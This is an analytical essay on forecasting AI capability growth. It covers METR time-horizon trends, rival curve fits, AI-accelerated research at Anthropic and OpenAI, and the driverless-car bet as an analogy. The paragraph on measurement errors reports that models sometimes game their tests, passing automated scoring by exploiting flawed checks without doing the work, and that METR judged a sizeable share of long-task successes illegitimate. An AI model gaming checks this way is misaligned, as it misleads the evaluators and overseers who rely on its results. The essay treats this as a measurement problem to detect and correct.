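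The next table also shows what happens if Opus 4.6's true horizon was at either end of its interval.

| Horizon in February 2026 | Doubling every 207 days | Every 131 days | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | December 2028 | November 2027 | May 2027 |
| 12 hours | April 2028 | June 2027 | January 2027 |
| 66 hours | November 2026 | July 2026 | June 2026 |

The forecast date varies by about 15 months across the middle row, depending on the choice of trend, and by 16 months down the middle column because of uncertainty about a single model. A forecaster can reduce that uncertainty by starting from the fitted line instead of from one model, but the line is also least certain at its recent end.

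Published projections mostly use the slower rates. Lee assumes a doubling every six or seven months and expects AI to complete week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. According to the engineering blog emptysqua.re's review of METR's paper, the trend suggests AI will reach month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031.

For late November 2026, the paths from 12 hours project 31 hours at the slowest rate, 55 at the middle rate and 113 at the fastest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted scores on Anthropic's own capability index into horizons rather than measuring the horizons directly. His estimate is closest to the slowest path, but the comparison is a little unfair to the other two because the paths start from Opus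 4.6, whose horizon was above the earlier trend.

All these dates refer to succeeding half the time, at tidy software tasks, without help.

### The rival S-curve and the models released since

Ge and colleagues' S-curve treats the horizon as a logistic function of a model's release date and is steepest in June 2025. Its average error on the 15 horizons they used is about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

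An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which for this curve was in June. GPT-5 came out two months later, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in the data Ge and colleagues used. The curve must have been below that value in June, so its ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours.

Their data stopped in November 2025 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The next month METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes on the same tasks, slightly over the ceiling but well within the margin of error. The decisive evidence came from later models, which METR measured on a changed set of tasks. The change raised GPT-5's horizon by about a third, and raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives six hours. Opus 4.6's horizon is twice that, and Mythos Preview's is more than two and a half times that. The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is still below the adjusted ceiling, so the case against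 the curve rests on the two models together.

The paper's other model is harder to dismiss. It splits a model's horizon into a base part, from pretraining and other work unrelated to reasoning, and a reasoning part:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Both *b* and *r* are S-curves in the model's release date, *d*, and *r* is zero for a model that does not reason before it answers. The parts multiply because reasoning helps little without a good base model and makes a good one much better. Ge and colleagues fitted this to METR's data and estimated that the base part reached its midpoint on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and that the reasoning part's midpoint is 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of progress as gains from base models were slowing.

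Ge and colleagues also tried exponentials in place of the two S-curves, and the average error rose from 14 minutes to about 54. They take this as a sign that S-shaped growth is more plausible. But if γ₂ is close to zero, the version with two exponentials turns into METR's single exponential, which misses by only 18 minutes. A more flexible formula should never fit worse than a special case of itself. This one did because they chose its parameters to match success on individual tasks and then scored it on horizons, so we can't tell from these errors which shape is right.

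The two-part model and METR's original exponential give similar forecasts until about July 2026, when the two-part model flattens. Both forecasts were too low even before then. Doubling every 207 days from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives about eight hours on the new tasks by that July, but Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours in the spring. The early failure of the S-curve is therefore not evidence for METR's original trend.

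It is harder to test whether growth flattened after July, because METR could no longer measure the best models with its task suite. Indirect evidence suggests that it didn't. The record score on Epoch AI's index rose 11.5 points between June and November 2026, or about two doublings if the five-point rule still holds. But five months is a short time, and nobody has checked the rule against models this strong.

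### Running out of tasks

A time horizon has no maximum score, so when models outgrow the tasks, the estimate becomes less certain. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails. The hardest tasks in its suite take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of those. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the model's estimate, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. The top of that range is more than double the bottom, a difference of over four months of progress at the recent pace. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

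Measuring how long people take to complete longer tasks is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it. METR can use expert estimates instead, but if experts guess that a task takes twice as long as it really does, a model that completes it will appear to handle tasks twice as long as it really can. Consistent overestimates for the longest tasks would bend the trend upwards.

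Cheating is another source of error. A model can sometimes pass a task's automated scoring without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the checks. METR uses language models and human reviewers to find such cheating, and rescores runs where necessary. This made so much difference to the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, that METR called its figures not robust. Metavert reports that METR judged at least 16% of successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

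If a model appears to succeed at half of a group of tasks but 16% of those successes are false, its real success rate is 42%. For a model whose success rate falls with task length as gradually as Opus 4.6's, excluding the false successes cuts the horizon by a factor of roughly 1.7, from an apparent 16 hours to a little over nine. This change in scoring, with no change in the model, equals more than three months of progress on the trend.

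METR published a substantial update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use a new measure called MCI alongside time horizons. The rest of the title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

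In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The zero on the first task, like GPT-3's zero on ARC-AGI, doesn't show whether the models came close. It is still informative for anyone extending the coding trend to all of AI research, because deciding what to test is a normal part of that research.

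Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation, because it works best on answers a computer can check. Companies find it harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

### Half the time, at software

Critics had made both points, about reliability and the narrow choice of tasks, long before the update. When Mythos Preview appeared on METR's chart, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that reliability has always been the main weakness of generative AI. Even when there were too few hard tasks to measure a model's limit at 50% success, the model still had plenty of room to improve at 80%, and more at 95%.

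How much this matters depends on whether someone checks the work. A model that succeeds half the time may save days for a programmer who reviews every result and discards the failures, but a company that sends the output straight to customers can't use such a model.

Requiring a higher success rate pushes forecast dates back. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, and closing that gap takes 3.4 doublings, or 10 to 23 months on METR's three trends. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, which is 11 doublings below the 50% horizon, or four years at 131 days per doubling. The 99% estimate is unreliable, however. METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could ruin the result. For example, if one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, no model can reach 99% at any task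 length.

The delay stays fixed only if the 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. METR says their trends are very similar and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. However, Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, while its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed the growing gap and suspected that noise in the long tasks was inflating the 50% figures. Mythos Preview later reached about four hours at 80%, more than three times Opus 4.6's 70 minutes. That result supports METR's view, though it comes from only one model.

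Marcus also compares people who extrapolate the trend to someone who sees a baby double its weight in four months and expects it to keep doubling until it leaves for college. Nobody disputes that the doubling will stop, so his argument about where it might stop is more useful. He thinks much of the recent progress came from combining language models with conventional tools, such as programs that run and check code. If so, the gains should be largest on tasks where such checks exist, which is roughly what METR found in November.

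Steve Newman argued in his newsletter Second Thoughts in 2025 that METR's first paper did not imply AGI within five years, though many readers believed it did. His article, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, points out that METR's tasks come from fields where language models are especially strong. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they rarely if ever involve other people. METR rated its longer tasks for "messiness" out of 16. The average was 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

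METR accepts most of this. Its tasks resemble work given to a new hire or freelancer who is new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's job. Follow-up work found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. But METR defends the trend. Horizons in other fields also grew exponentially at similar rates, though from very different levels, and the first paper found about the same trend for messier and tidier tasks.

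If that holds, AI will reach a given horizon later in fields where it is weaker. A field where horizons are a tenth as long as in software is 3.3 doublings behind, or about 14 months at the middle rate, and one where they are a hundredth as long is 29 months behind. This happened with one of Newman's own examples, the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which models could hardly solve in 2025 and had nearly mastered by September 2026.

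Newman had also questioned the assumption that AI improves at the same rate in every kind of work. Solar panels and wind turbines both get cheaper as production grows, he notes, but turbines get cheaper more slowly, and AI may likewise improve more slowly at some kinds of work than at others. If so, the gap between software and those kinds of work widens every year. METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks can't rule this out, because it included no very messy tasks.

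Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people on its tasks, and that they were an unrepresentative group of its peers. If they were all slow by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. METR says its timings probably overstate how long an expert would need, because professionals usually know their projects already. The trend would be distorted only if the error grew with the length of the task. That is possible, since knowing a project probably saves more time on a week's work than on a five-minute fix.

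Work inside the AI companies is a more direct test than any of these arguments, because nobody has tidied the tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

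## Research inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Research tasks at an AI company matter more for forecasting than most office work, because they produce the next AI model. If AI speeds up that research, better models arrive sooner and can speed it up again. A straight trend would then bend upwards, and anyone who extended the old line would predict too late a date for general intelligence.

The mathematician I. J. Good made an extreme version of this argument in 1965. He thought a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would certainly follow. People now call this process recursive self-improvement. Until 2026 the debate about it was mostly theoretical, but there are now some measurements from inside the companies.

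### When the loop sustains itself

A feedback loop doesn't have to end in an explosion, because each improvement may make the next one harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out which of the two effects wins. Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing. Human researchers and AI both contribute to such improvements, and higher efficiency in turn makes AI more capable. Even with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of computing, growth speeds up if

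s + a · c > 1

If efficiency is already 1% higher, the amount that research adds to it each year changes by *s*%. A 1% increase in efficiency also makes AI *c*% more capable, and a 1% increase in AI capability raises the yearly addition by *a*%. The threshold is one because a quantity that is 1% larger needs a yearly addition that is 1% larger to keep growing at the same rate. If the sum is below one, growth slows and the loop fades.

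In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, *s* is well below one. Ideas get harder to find, so firms need more and more researchers to keep growth steady. In AI research, *a* · *c* would have to make up the difference.

To estimate the loop's strength, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition as a · c/(1 − s) > 1 and measured capability in points on Epoch AI's index. They estimated from past data that gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency. They also assumed that efficiency and research effort had each been tripling every year, so that 1% more effort yields about 1% more efficiency. The loop then sustains itself only if each extra point raises the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%. Based on the productivity gains that AI engineers report, each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the loop's strength about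 0.6.

A loop of that strength can still speed up progress a lot. If a company hires researchers who raise efficiency by 1%, the resulting better AI eventually adds another 0.6%, that gain adds a further 0.36%, and so on, until the total approaches 2.5%. The company has more than doubled the effect of its new researchers without any self-sustaining acceleration. The contributions stop shrinking only if the loop's strength is one or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and similarly concludes that progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and that a system can start to amplify itself before any acceleration becomes visible. A measured doubling in the pace of progress is therefore not enough to show whether the loop has become self-sustaining.

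The estimate of 0.6 is also uncertain. The tripling in efficiency covers only pretraining, and Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, which 9% exceeds. But the 9% relies on what engineers say about their own productivity, and the loop is weaker if they exaggerate. The team thinks the response has been rising and doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

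The loop can also weaken as it runs. Suppose training requires two processes that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that one to almost nothing halves the total computing required, and then progress stops until someone improves the other. Similarly, if software runs a chip at 50% of its possible speed, AI can double that speed only once. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They also allow for a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at work a computer can check, including the optimisation of AI training, while its wider economic usefulness improves at the old pace.

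### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It published its assessment on 5 November, and thezvi quotes long passages of it in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of the computing used in training, internal surveys, staff numbers, and figures for spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, though some sensitive topics were off limits.

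METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

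The estimate varies considerably with the data and method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The last column of the table shows each speed-up as extra progress over one year.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Extra progress in a year, at the old pace |
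|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 | 11 months |
| Lowest result across analyses | 1.1 | 5 weeks |
| Highest result across analyses | 2.9 | 23 months |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 | 5 months |

Part of the measured acceleration comes from models that the public can't use. Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at 1.7 in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

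According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. With the internal models added, the series looks more like a trend break. A single jump brings a forecast forward by a fixed number of months, while a steeper slope keeps bringing it forward for as long as the slope lasts.

Unreleased models can make a trend look steeper than it is, though, if a chart doesn't use the same kind of date for every model. Companies usually release a model some time after they finish training it. If the delay is two months, and a chart dates the older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, fourteen months of progress appear to take twelve. A measured speed-up of 1.9 would then really be about 1.6.

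METR hadn't expected this finding, which is one reason to take it seriously. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary on the repost site uncutnews.ch, includes METR's reasoning. Because returns to research diminish and progress depends on growth in computing, METR thought a marked acceleration would require a remarkable increase in other inputs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's staff still disagreed after seeing the internal evidence, but most of those on the project came to accept a speed-up of about two times.

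### How much credit AI deserves

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks that other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

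Nobody can derive the 80% figure from a graph of benchmark scores. METR (2026) pointed out in July that crediting progress to AI requires estimating the separate contributions of human research and training compute. Benchmark scores also lag behind research, because an improvement can affect them only once there is a finished model to test.

Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity are only a rough guide. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into a faster company. METR (2026) had been equally sceptical in the spring, when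 it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It objected to the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported its case.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this increase that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic. But the calculation assumes that each line is as good as before and no wordier, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

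Even a true twelvefold personal gain could leave the company only about twice as fast. Suppose AI speeds up half of a research project by a factor of 12, while the other half consists of waiting for experiments to finish. The project then takes 54% as long, so it is about 1.8 times as fast. If AI made the first half instantaneous, the project would still be only twice as fast. Large personal gains are therefore compatible with METR's figure but don't confirm it, because the overall speedup also depends on how much of the work AI doesn't speed up.

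The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer a competing explanation. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, they found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI. It also doesn't directly contradict METR. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and research budgets also pay for staff, data and experiments.

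The research budget also pays for AI agents, which makes it hard to separate spending from help by AI as explanations for progress. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. An economist who adds up spending will attribute the agents' work to a larger budget, while someone who asks employees what helped them will credit AI. Both are partly right, because the work depends on having useful agents and on paying to run them.

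Forecasters still need to know whether the gain comes from better models or from running more agents. If better models do more with the same budget, the gain can continue when spending levels off, but running many more agents takes a larger budget every year, and by Cunningham and colleagues' definition that gain isn't self-sustaining. Their model also includes a second loop, in which more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more computing. They expect this loop to be slower.

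Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals, which Naam thinks explains much of its speedup. A company that trails can adopt methods that others have already shown to work, and it loses that advantage once it leads. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models fits this explanation. For forecasting when AI in general will reach some level, 1.4 is probably the more relevant number. It may be too low, because METR had inside access only to Anthropic, and other companies also have unreleased models.

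METR also says its estimate might be too high, and one reason is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was a quarter faster than the pace METR measured for those years, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. The 2024 trend break in Epoch AI's index had the same weakness.

METR also says 1.9 might be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and Anthropic's index has at times understated how much more useful the models became in practice. But the index consists mainly of tasks with answers a computer can check, and a narrow acceleration would show up first on such tasks.

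Outsiders can't evaluate most of this evidence. METR gave Anthropic a full assessment of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still state its conclusions freely. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The 80% is therefore an expert opinion that nobody outside the two organisations can reproduce.

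Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and found that the report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

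McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress. To be useful here, that analysis would need to separate AI's contribution from those of staff, experiments and spending. The loss curve Kaplan published in December shows prediction error falling, but not whether people or AI found the improvements.

Whether the acceleration continues depends on bottlenecks, the subject METR was least sure about. It saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, computing or data would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view.

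### What agents manage on real research tasks

While METR's assessment covers the models that come out of the research, OpenAI has published data on the research itself, showing how often its agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. According to its November update, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October.

An AI classifier produces such figures. For its September report, OpenAI had the classifier review agents' sessions, estimate how long a person would have needed for each task, and judge whether the agent succeeded. The company left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Over the preceding six months, a researcher had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. METR's time horizon, by contrast, measures what a model can do without help.

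Researchers also increasingly gave agents longer and higher-level work during the year. The success rate understates how much the agents improved if researchers also began handing over the harder two-hour tasks, and overstates it if they learned which tasks to keep for themselves.

A rise from 23% to 46% can speed up research considerably, even though the agents still fail more often than they succeed. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, while explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task from scratch.

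| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, no agent used | 180 minutes | 1.0 |
| 23% | 159 minutes | 1.1 |
| 46% | 117 minutes | 1.5 |
| 80% | 56 minutes | 3.2 |

Agents that were barely worth using in March would save a third of the researcher's time by October. Unreliable agents could contribute in this way to a speed-up like the one METR found. The example leaves out the cost of the agents and the damage from unnoticed mistakes, and it covers only tasks that researchers can describe well enough to delegate.

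OpenAI's other figures suggest that agents had become part of ordinary work by the summer. In mid-August, agents in the research organisation did 3.1 working days of labour for every working day of human labour. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's computing capacity had also grown. Attendance fell at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these numbers.

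### Why 16 minutes and nine hours can both be right

Ramez Naam gets a much less impressive result from the same kind of data. Naam finds that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Google published a similar chart when it announced its model Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers a single period, so it shows no trend.

Estimates from benchmarks are far higher. Naam uses the five-point rule to convert scores on the capability index into time horizons. This gives about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times his figure, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times his figure. He concludes that the well-known charts are badly misleading about what AI can do in practice.

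Naam's figure of 16 minutes already includes an adjustment in the agents' favour. He raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for failures caused by ambiguous or impossible requests and broken tools, which have little to do with an agent's ability. If one task in ten is impossible, for example, an agent that completes 72% of all tasks completes 80% of the possible ones, so its 80% horizon is the task length at which its raw success rate is 72%.

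The effect is large because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 has a slope of about 0.6, so lowering the required success rate from 80% to 72% doubles the horizon. If one task in five were impossible, the corrected horizon would be about four times as long. Such a correction can change Naam's number considerably, but it can't plausibly close a 33-fold gap.

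The 16-minute horizon also implies much the same performance as OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. With a slope of 0.6, an agent with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes has a 50% horizon of about two hours and 40 minutes. Much of the difference between Naam's figure and OpenAI's comes from the success rate each chose to emphasise.

Other differences help explain the gap between company data and benchmarks at the same success rate. METR's timings come from people new to a project, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes a newcomer ten hours may therefore take an insider only one. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for insiders, this difference alone could account for a factor of up to ten in the 33-fold gap.

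On the same curve, the remaining factor of about three is only the difference between an 80% and a 66% success rate on tasks of equal length. A drop of that size wouldn't be surprising on work messier than METR's tasks, since a researcher's request may be vague and the result has to work inside a large, changing codebase.

Converting index scores to time horizons may add some error. In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's index to predict an 80% horizon of around six hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR later measured about four hours. The prediction was good by the standards of this field, but about 50% too high.

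Both sets of numbers can be right because they cover different work. The benchmark figure is for tidy tasks, timed on people new to them, while the company figure is for whatever researchers asked for. The company data are more relevant to how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so nobody outside can check METR's finding against the success of agents at the same company.

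A constant gap would only delay a forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 15 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days and 22 months if it doubles every 131. Naam accepts this kind of calculation but argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the delay will grow every month.

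Results on OpenAI's longer tasks suggest the opposite. The success rate rose from 23% to 46% in seven months, an increase of 1.05 in log-odds. With a slope of 0.6, that corresponds to a horizon almost six times as long, or a doubling about every 85 days. With a slope of 1, the horizon nearly triples, doubling about every 140 days. Both rates are in line with METR's recent trends, but the calculation uses only two points and assumes that the tasks stayed comparable.

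The two findings can both be true if most of the improvement came before June, or if agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones. The second explanation is plausible if many failures on short tasks come from unclear requests and broken tools, which a more capable model can't always fix. Four months of data is too little to tell which explanation is right, especially since the company revised its method in November.

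OpenAI's agents produced more output in every category of research activity in August than in January, with notable gains in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total. As agents take over more of the coding, the company expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the main limit on progress.

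## Driverless cars, hidden requirements and rare breakthroughs

Years of good progress can still leave AI far from its goal if the remaining tasks are the hardest. Driverless cars have been in this position since about 2010. They could handle ordinary roads early on, and engineers have spent most of the time since then on the situations they couldn't handle.

### A bet on the year 2026

In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over a 150-mile desert course. According to the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2015), the competitors got only 7 miles, but several vehicles finished the following year's race. In 2007 the agency moved the contest to a mock town with other traffic. By 2010 Google had cars driving themselves on public roads, with a person behind the wheel to take over when necessary.

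That November Ryan Avent argued that his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because driverless cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. The journalist Timothy B. Lee bet him $500 that they wouldn't be. Lee (2010) set out the terms in *A Bet*. For Avent to win, someone without a licence had to be able to get into a car in Washington on his daughter's 16th birthday, give it an address in Philadelphia, take a nap and wake up there. The car had to be generally available, either to buy or as a taxi, and nobody could help guide it, on board or remotely.

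Lee expected trouble from bad weather, the long process of turning a prototype into a product, lawsuits and timid regulators. He thought sixteen years might be enough to solve either the technical or the legal problems. But politicians wouldn't start on the legal ones until prototypes were about as safe as human drivers, so the two delays would add up.

The bet came due in March 2026, and Lee won. He and Avent looked back on it on *AI Summer*, his podcast with Ball, and the episode notes describe Lee as "right for the wrong reasons". Regulation had been less of an obstacle than he expected. Logistics and the many unusual situations on the road had done more to slow Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of Google's project.

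Lee's broader forecast was less accurate than his bet. He had doubted that consumers would get driverless cars before the 2030s, but in the month he won the bet, Waymo was selling half a million rides a week in ten American markets, which did not include Washington or Philadelphia.

The ban on remote help could also have decided the bet. In California, Waymo's cars stop for help from a remote employee 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. The drive from Washington to Philadelphia is about 140 miles, so a car with that rate would average 0.7 stops. If the stops come at random, it would have a roughly even chance of arriving without one.

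People inside the industry made worse forecasts than Lee did. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, once hoped that his son wouldn't need a licence because driverless cars would be plentiful by 2020. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes that Urmson later expected such cars to join the roads slowly, over 30 to 50 years. In March 2018 Waymo forecast that up to 20,000 electric Jaguars would be built for its service in the first two years of production, which could provide a million trips a day. By January 2021 its fleet was still 600 vehicles, according to a *Financial Times* article quoted in Fix Oahu's *Updated Reality for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Waymo reached half a million rides a week eight years after the forecast, which is about 7% of a million a day.

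### What the ride counts show

Waymo has announced its number of weekly paid rides at irregular intervals. The first two figures in the table come from Silicon UK's *Waymo Doubles Weekly Paid Robotaxi Trips Since May*, and the last two from InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

| Date | Paid rides a week | Increase per month since the last row | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
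| May 2024 | 50,000 | | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 17,000 | 3 months |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 19,000 | 6 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 23,000 | 11 months |

Growth in Waymo's weekly paid robotaxi rides has been much closer to linear than exponential. In *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, Oh describes tenfold growth in less than two years, but each doubling took about twice as long as the one before, while the monthly increase rose only slightly.

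The choice of trend affects how close Waymo would come to its target of a million rides a week in 2026, which Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026) reported in February. Adding 23,000 weekly rides each month from March gives about 700,000 by the end of December, while doubling every 11 months gives about 880,000.

Driverless rides have grown more slowly in California, where the regulator publishes monthly figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in September 2026, up 50% in a year. At that rate, rides double about every 20 months. Weekly rides fell in July and August, after Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, then rose by 24% in September. A forecaster could have mistaken the summer dip for a plateau when it was the result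 of an operational decision.

Ride counts measure driving ability only indirectly, because they also depend on the number of cars, the area they may serve and how many people want a taxi. The rate of remote help is a more direct measure, and it was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026. Collisions per mile fell over the same period, to 6.0 per million miles, counting even the lightest contact. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. This is the company's own analysis, but if it is roughly right, Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers in those areas, even though they still need help about every 200 miles, which is more often than most human drivers do.

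Waymo was operating in 13 American metropolitan areas by September 2026, according to Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026). It has announced plans for Madrid and Toronto, where it hopes to carry its first riders in 2028. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox also have robotaxis in the United States, and Lee, in *AI Summer*, lists Apollo Go, WeRide and Pony as the leading Chinese services.

Coverage within a city can still be small. Waymo's Las Vegas service covers 24 square miles. A stricter test comes from a $10,000 bet between the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood, described in Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*. Carmack wins if, by 1 January 2030, people in major cities can own or pay to ride in cars that perform all driving tasks under all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies.

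### Slow progress, or a distant finish line?

No single data series covers driving ability from 2010 to 2026, so we can't rule out that the technology simply improved slowly. But most of the evidence suggests that the goal was harder to reach than it looked. Lee wrote in 2010 that driving on typical roads in normal conditions was practically solved, and that the failures were the hard part.

Rare situations stay hidden because it usually takes many miles of driving to encounter them. If a hazard turns up once every 10 million miles on average, a test fleet that has driven a million miles has a 90% chance of never having encountered it. Over 270 million miles, it would turn up about 27 times.

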